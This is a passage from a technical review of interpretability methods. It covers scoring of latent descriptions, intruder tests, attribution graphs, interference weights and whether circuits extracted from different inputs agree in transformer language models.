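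Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the site's code. If the marks on non-activating examples were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly better than the language models. A second rule, which scored 0.969, only counts the marks, so it does not depend on their positions.

OpenAI's 2023 test had a similar weakness. The published files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. Suppose a rule predicts activity at every token in those five excerpts and none elsewhere. Across 400 neurons, its predictions had a mean correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule, but the result shows that a score can be fairly high without any information about which token in an excerpt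 activates the neuron.

Neuronpedia's scorers may not have used the shortcut either. For each of three language models, Chen found 11 activating examples whose middle token was unmarked. A scorer using the shortcut would reject all 11, but each model correctly accepted 9 or 10. All three models also rejected the five non-activating examples with a marked middle token. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks.

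### What do the scores track?

Despite these problems, better descriptions tend to score higher. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But fuzzing was the least reliable test when van der Ben and colleagues changed the wording, so its usefulness may depend on how researchers set it up. In the attempt to rewrite Pythia, descriptions with higher detection scores had higher sensitivity and specificity.

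Explanations also remain predictive when researchers remove the shortcut. Chen cut excerpts at random positions, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. On these excerpts, a commercial model called Jev had a mean simulation score of 0.331 over 49 latents, compared with 0.013 when it received descriptions of other latents. Most of the 0.331 came from predicting which tokens within an excerpt would activate the latent. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts, but the latents ranked in a similar order on both sets (rank correlation 0.73). The shortcut may therefore inflate scores without changing the order much, although 49 latents are too few to rule out smaller changes.

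Newer tests address some of the other problems. Sampling across activation quantiles tests a description against weak activations as well as strong ones. Zhang and Wang had a model rank texts with low, medium and high activation. They also tried this method on 80 synthetic latents, comparing the correct description of each with one that reversed high and medium activations. Ranking gave the correct description the higher score for all 80 latents, while tests based only on whether the latent fires did so for at most 22.

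Other tests, like PRISM's, use new text written to fit the description. *SAEExplainer* uses the resulting activations to train the model that writes descriptions. Its training includes hard negatives, which are plausible descriptions whose texts activate the latent much less than the best description's texts do. On two layers in each of three models, the trained model's descriptions had success rates of 27% to 58%, compared with 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions. The comparison favours the trained model because its training rewarded much the same thing that the test measures.

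Testing a description on text generated to fit it works well for finding descriptions that are too broad, but it can't show what a description leaves out. The two-concept unit would activate on every text written to fit the label "A", and the test would never produce a text about B. Researchers would need to combine this test with examples from the whole activation range.

### Testing the examples themselves

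A bad score may result from a problem with the unit, the model that wrote the description or the model that scored it. The intruder test avoids some of this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), people or language models see four passages that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't, and try to pick out the intruder. All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the activation range. The intruder also has marked tokens, chosen at random, so the presence of marks doesn't identify it.

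Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The participants were the researchers themselves, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent on average.

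A variant tests whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If the meaning didn't change with strength, nobody should be able to pick out that passage more often than chance (20%). Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time when it was one of the weakest and the other four were among the strongest. When a strong passage was placed among weak ones, the model never did better than chance and sometimes did clearly worse (about 13%). These latents' meanings therefore seem to change with strength, though the asymmetry suggests that the result also depends on how the model approaches the task.

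A unit with two clear meanings can fail the intruder test. In the top tenth of the two-concept unit's activations, about 37% of the tokens are A and 63% are B. Four tokens drawn at random from this group have a 50% chance of splitting three to one between the concepts. The participant then sees two odd ones out and has to guess. In the lowest tenth, nearly all the tokens are B, so this unit would be easier to recognise from its weakest activations than from its strongest.

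Leaving out the description does not solve the problem of the random transformers either. A latent that fires on a single word would easily pass the intruder test whether or not the network had been trained, because the same word would be marked in all four activating passages.

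## Do connections pooled over many inputs reveal the model's general wiring?

Even a perfect description of every unit would leave out how the units affect one another. Researchers usually study this one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how units influenced each other while a language model processed a single prompt. Their units are the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

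activation of the source × weight from source to target on this prompt.

The method holds attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt. This makes the effects linear, so the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. One prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends after the first letter of its acronym, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for each of the last three words feed features that promote that word's initial, and these feed a "say DAG" feature.

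That graph explains one completion. To predict behaviour on untraced prompts, researchers want a graph that holds for all of them. They can't simply overlay the graphs for single prompts, because many features are too specific to recur. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

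Part of each connection is the same on every prompt, because a feature always writes along the same directions and a later feature always reads along its own fixed directions. This part is the virtual weight, the dot product of the first feature's write vector and the second's read vector. For example, if a feature writes (1, 2) and a later one reads (3, −1), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 = 1, so an activation of 4 in the first adds 4 × 1 = 4 to the second's input.

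Superposition creates virtual weights between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in networks that pass many signals through few dimensions. Suppose a network has to pass three signals through two dimensions, and each signal should affect only its own output. If the signals' directions are 120° apart, each signal has a weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to the other two, where the weights should be 0. The weights of −0.5 are interference weights, which are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

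Interference weights can be large. Ameisen and colleagues checked which pairs among 1,000 features of an 18-layer model ever fired together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant share connected features that never fired together. Some of those pairs may fire together on text outside the sample, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Weighting by how often features fire together

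One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a statistic pooled over many tokens. Let aᵢ be the source's activation, aⱼ the target's, and E the average over tokens. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions:

expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × E[aᵢ × [aⱼ > 0]]

target-weighted ERA (TWERA) = V × E[aᵢ × aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

The inner bracket in the first formula is 1 when the target fires and 0 otherwise, so ERA is the average amount the source adds to an active target. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target fires strongly, because weak activations are often polysemantic.

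In the invented pairs below, the source has an activation of 2 whenever it fires, and the target has 3. The source fires on 1% of tokens.

| Pair | V | Target fires on | Both fire on | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight, rarely together | 10 | 1% | 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| Small weight, often together | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Large weight, rare target | 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |
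| Source silences target | −10 | 1% | Never | 0 | 0 |

The first pair's weight is 20 times the second's, but both of its scores are 250 times lower. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming games connected it to unrelated concepts. Sorting by TWERA moved most of those down the list and kept a sensible connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

But a low score doesn't prove that a connection is interference. On the one token in a million where the first pair fires together, the source adds 20 to the target's input, which may determine what the model does. TWERA keeps the rare target in the third row from scoring low because it divides by the target's average activation. This doesn't help with a rare cause of a common target, which would score low like the first row.

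Inhibition is even harder to capture. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress features that make the model decline to answer. When this suppression works, the two kinds of feature don't fire together, so both scores are zero no matter how strong the connection is. A graph built from these scores would therefore omit a connection that helps explain why the model sometimes makes up answers.

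Both scores also cover only the direct path at a single token position, so they miss information that attention heads bring from elsewhere in the text. The single-prompt graph includes that information but does not show why the heads moved it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the heads attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it.

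The weighting can also overstate weak connections. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with a high TWERA, because frequent joint firing can make up for a weak connection. They had more success when they narrowed the inputs. For two-number additions from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense, such as one from a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to a feature for sums that end in 5. The resulting wiring diagram describes addition in general, but it may omit what the same features do in other text.

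### How much of a tiny model is interference?

Firing together is only a proxy for whether a connection matters to the output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how much connections matter more directly, in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

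The opening example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to finish with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they ablate the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to output token j,

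effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × [j is the next token]],

where s is the source's activation and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to j. The example below shows how a large weight can have little effect. Both sources have an activation of 1.

| Weight | Probability of token j | How often j comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
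|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | Never | 0.0045 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.105 | 0.090 |

The weight of 3 does slight harm because it promotes a token that other connections have already made very unlikely. The same happens with "utions", which is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

The share of weights that counts as interference depends on the score used. Effectiveness has no natural cut-off, so Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss. It started at about 3.38 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms).

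| Least effective weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

By this standard, 70% of the weights are nearly irrelevant. Helpfulness took too much computation to measure for all of them, so the researchers sampled 7,765. Of these, 47.6% helped on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% did harm, though many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The harmful effects added up to only about 8% of the total for the helpful weights.

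Helpfulness is also an average of positive and negative effects, and a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. A weight that counts as harmful overall may therefore be useful in a particular context.

Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones promoted Chinese punctuation and characters. For weights into a feature, Turner and colleagues recompute the feature's activation without the weight, so effectiveness captures some inhibition that ERA misses. This helped them explain a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. Its most effective inputs included negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which keep it from firing on those tokens.

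The diagram was still unreadable with interference removed. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that the problem is the choice of units, and that a better set would need far fewer connections.

### Do circuits from different inputs agree?

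Another way to look for general wiring is to extract a circuit for one task from different sets of inputs and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the copying task they also used to measure cancellation. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and from a mixture of all four. With three draws for each condition and the same five Pythia models, they extracted 75 circuits. They used ACDC, an algorithm that tests one connection at a time and removes it if doing so barely changes the output.

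They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits each contain a random share p of all connections, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). The last column shows this value.

| Model | Same band, different draw | Different bands | Random circuits of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
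| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

All the overlaps are far above chance. Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But in the largest model, two circuits from the same band share only about 56% of their connections, compared with 54% across bands, so circuits within a band differ almost as much as circuits from different bands. Someone who compared only the lists might miss this and conclude that the model handles rare and common words through different circuits.

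To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that only one band had selected. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the added connections helped almost equally on every band. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. In the four larger models, keeping only the connections shared by all five conditions lowered accuracy, but keeping those shared by at least three recovered at least 99% of the loss.

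The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits having more connections. ACDC also ignores token positions, so the comparison could miss cases where bands use the same connection at different positions.

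To check that their test could detect a difference where one exists, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required answering from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone and 0.789 for repeated extractions of the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

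### When chance and list order produce an overlap

Bayat Makou and colleagues could interpret their overlaps because they had something to compare them with. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such a comparison. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They compared two models on the same tasks rather than one model on different inputs, but the overlap measures raise the same problems.

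For each model, Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. On problems that both models solved, the lists had an overlap of 0.666, but most of that overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software took tied heads in numerical order, which favored the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, so the original figure is weak evidence that the models share much of their circuitry.

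Sheng and Fu also compared groups of similar connections. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a baseline that drew groups at random according to their scores. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size from the sparse model. Both results were close to chance, even though the second overlap was much higher. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their extraction rule, tie-breaking rule and random baseline along with any overlap.

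### One mechanism in several lists, and several in one

Different lists of connections can describe the same mechanism if a model has redundant routes. Suppose two connections, p and q, each carry a signal of 1, and the output is min(1, p + q). Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output to 0. An algorithm that tests p first will drop p and keep q, while one that tests q first will do the opposite. The two resulting circuits don't overlap, although they produce the same output. Small differences between inputs can also change which connection is kept, which is how Bayat Makou and colleagues explain their results. The low overlap between Méloux and colleagues' circuits from sums and medians is therefore not enough to show that the two statistics found different mechanisms.

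Pooling can also merge circuits that never work together. Suppose the model relies on connections a and b for half of the prompts and on c and d for the other half, and each connection has an effect of 1 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. All four have a mean effect of 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.2 returns a four-connection circuit that the model never uses as a whole. If the model instead relies on a and b for 90% of the prompts, the means for c and d fall to 0.1, and the cut-off removes the second circuit from the list.

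Real tasks may contain such mixtures. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where the model must work out who receives something. In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two clearly separate clusters, depending on whether the recipient is the first or second person named in the sentence.

Prompts for the same task cluster differently in other models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompts with the two name orders share a cluster, while passive sentences and prompts that mention three people instead of two each form their own. On a sequence-completion task, a Llama model had a separate cluster for the shortest patterns, but Qwen's clusters mixed all lengths. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the wording of a task which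 prompts are safe to pool.

The circuits for separate clusters could still be alternative lists of connections for one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the GPT-2 study did not test whether the circuits transfer. Running each cluster's circuit on the other cluster's prompts would help settle this, provided that the test keeps only the circuit's own connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, this looser test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, enough to make almost any two circuits look interchangeable.
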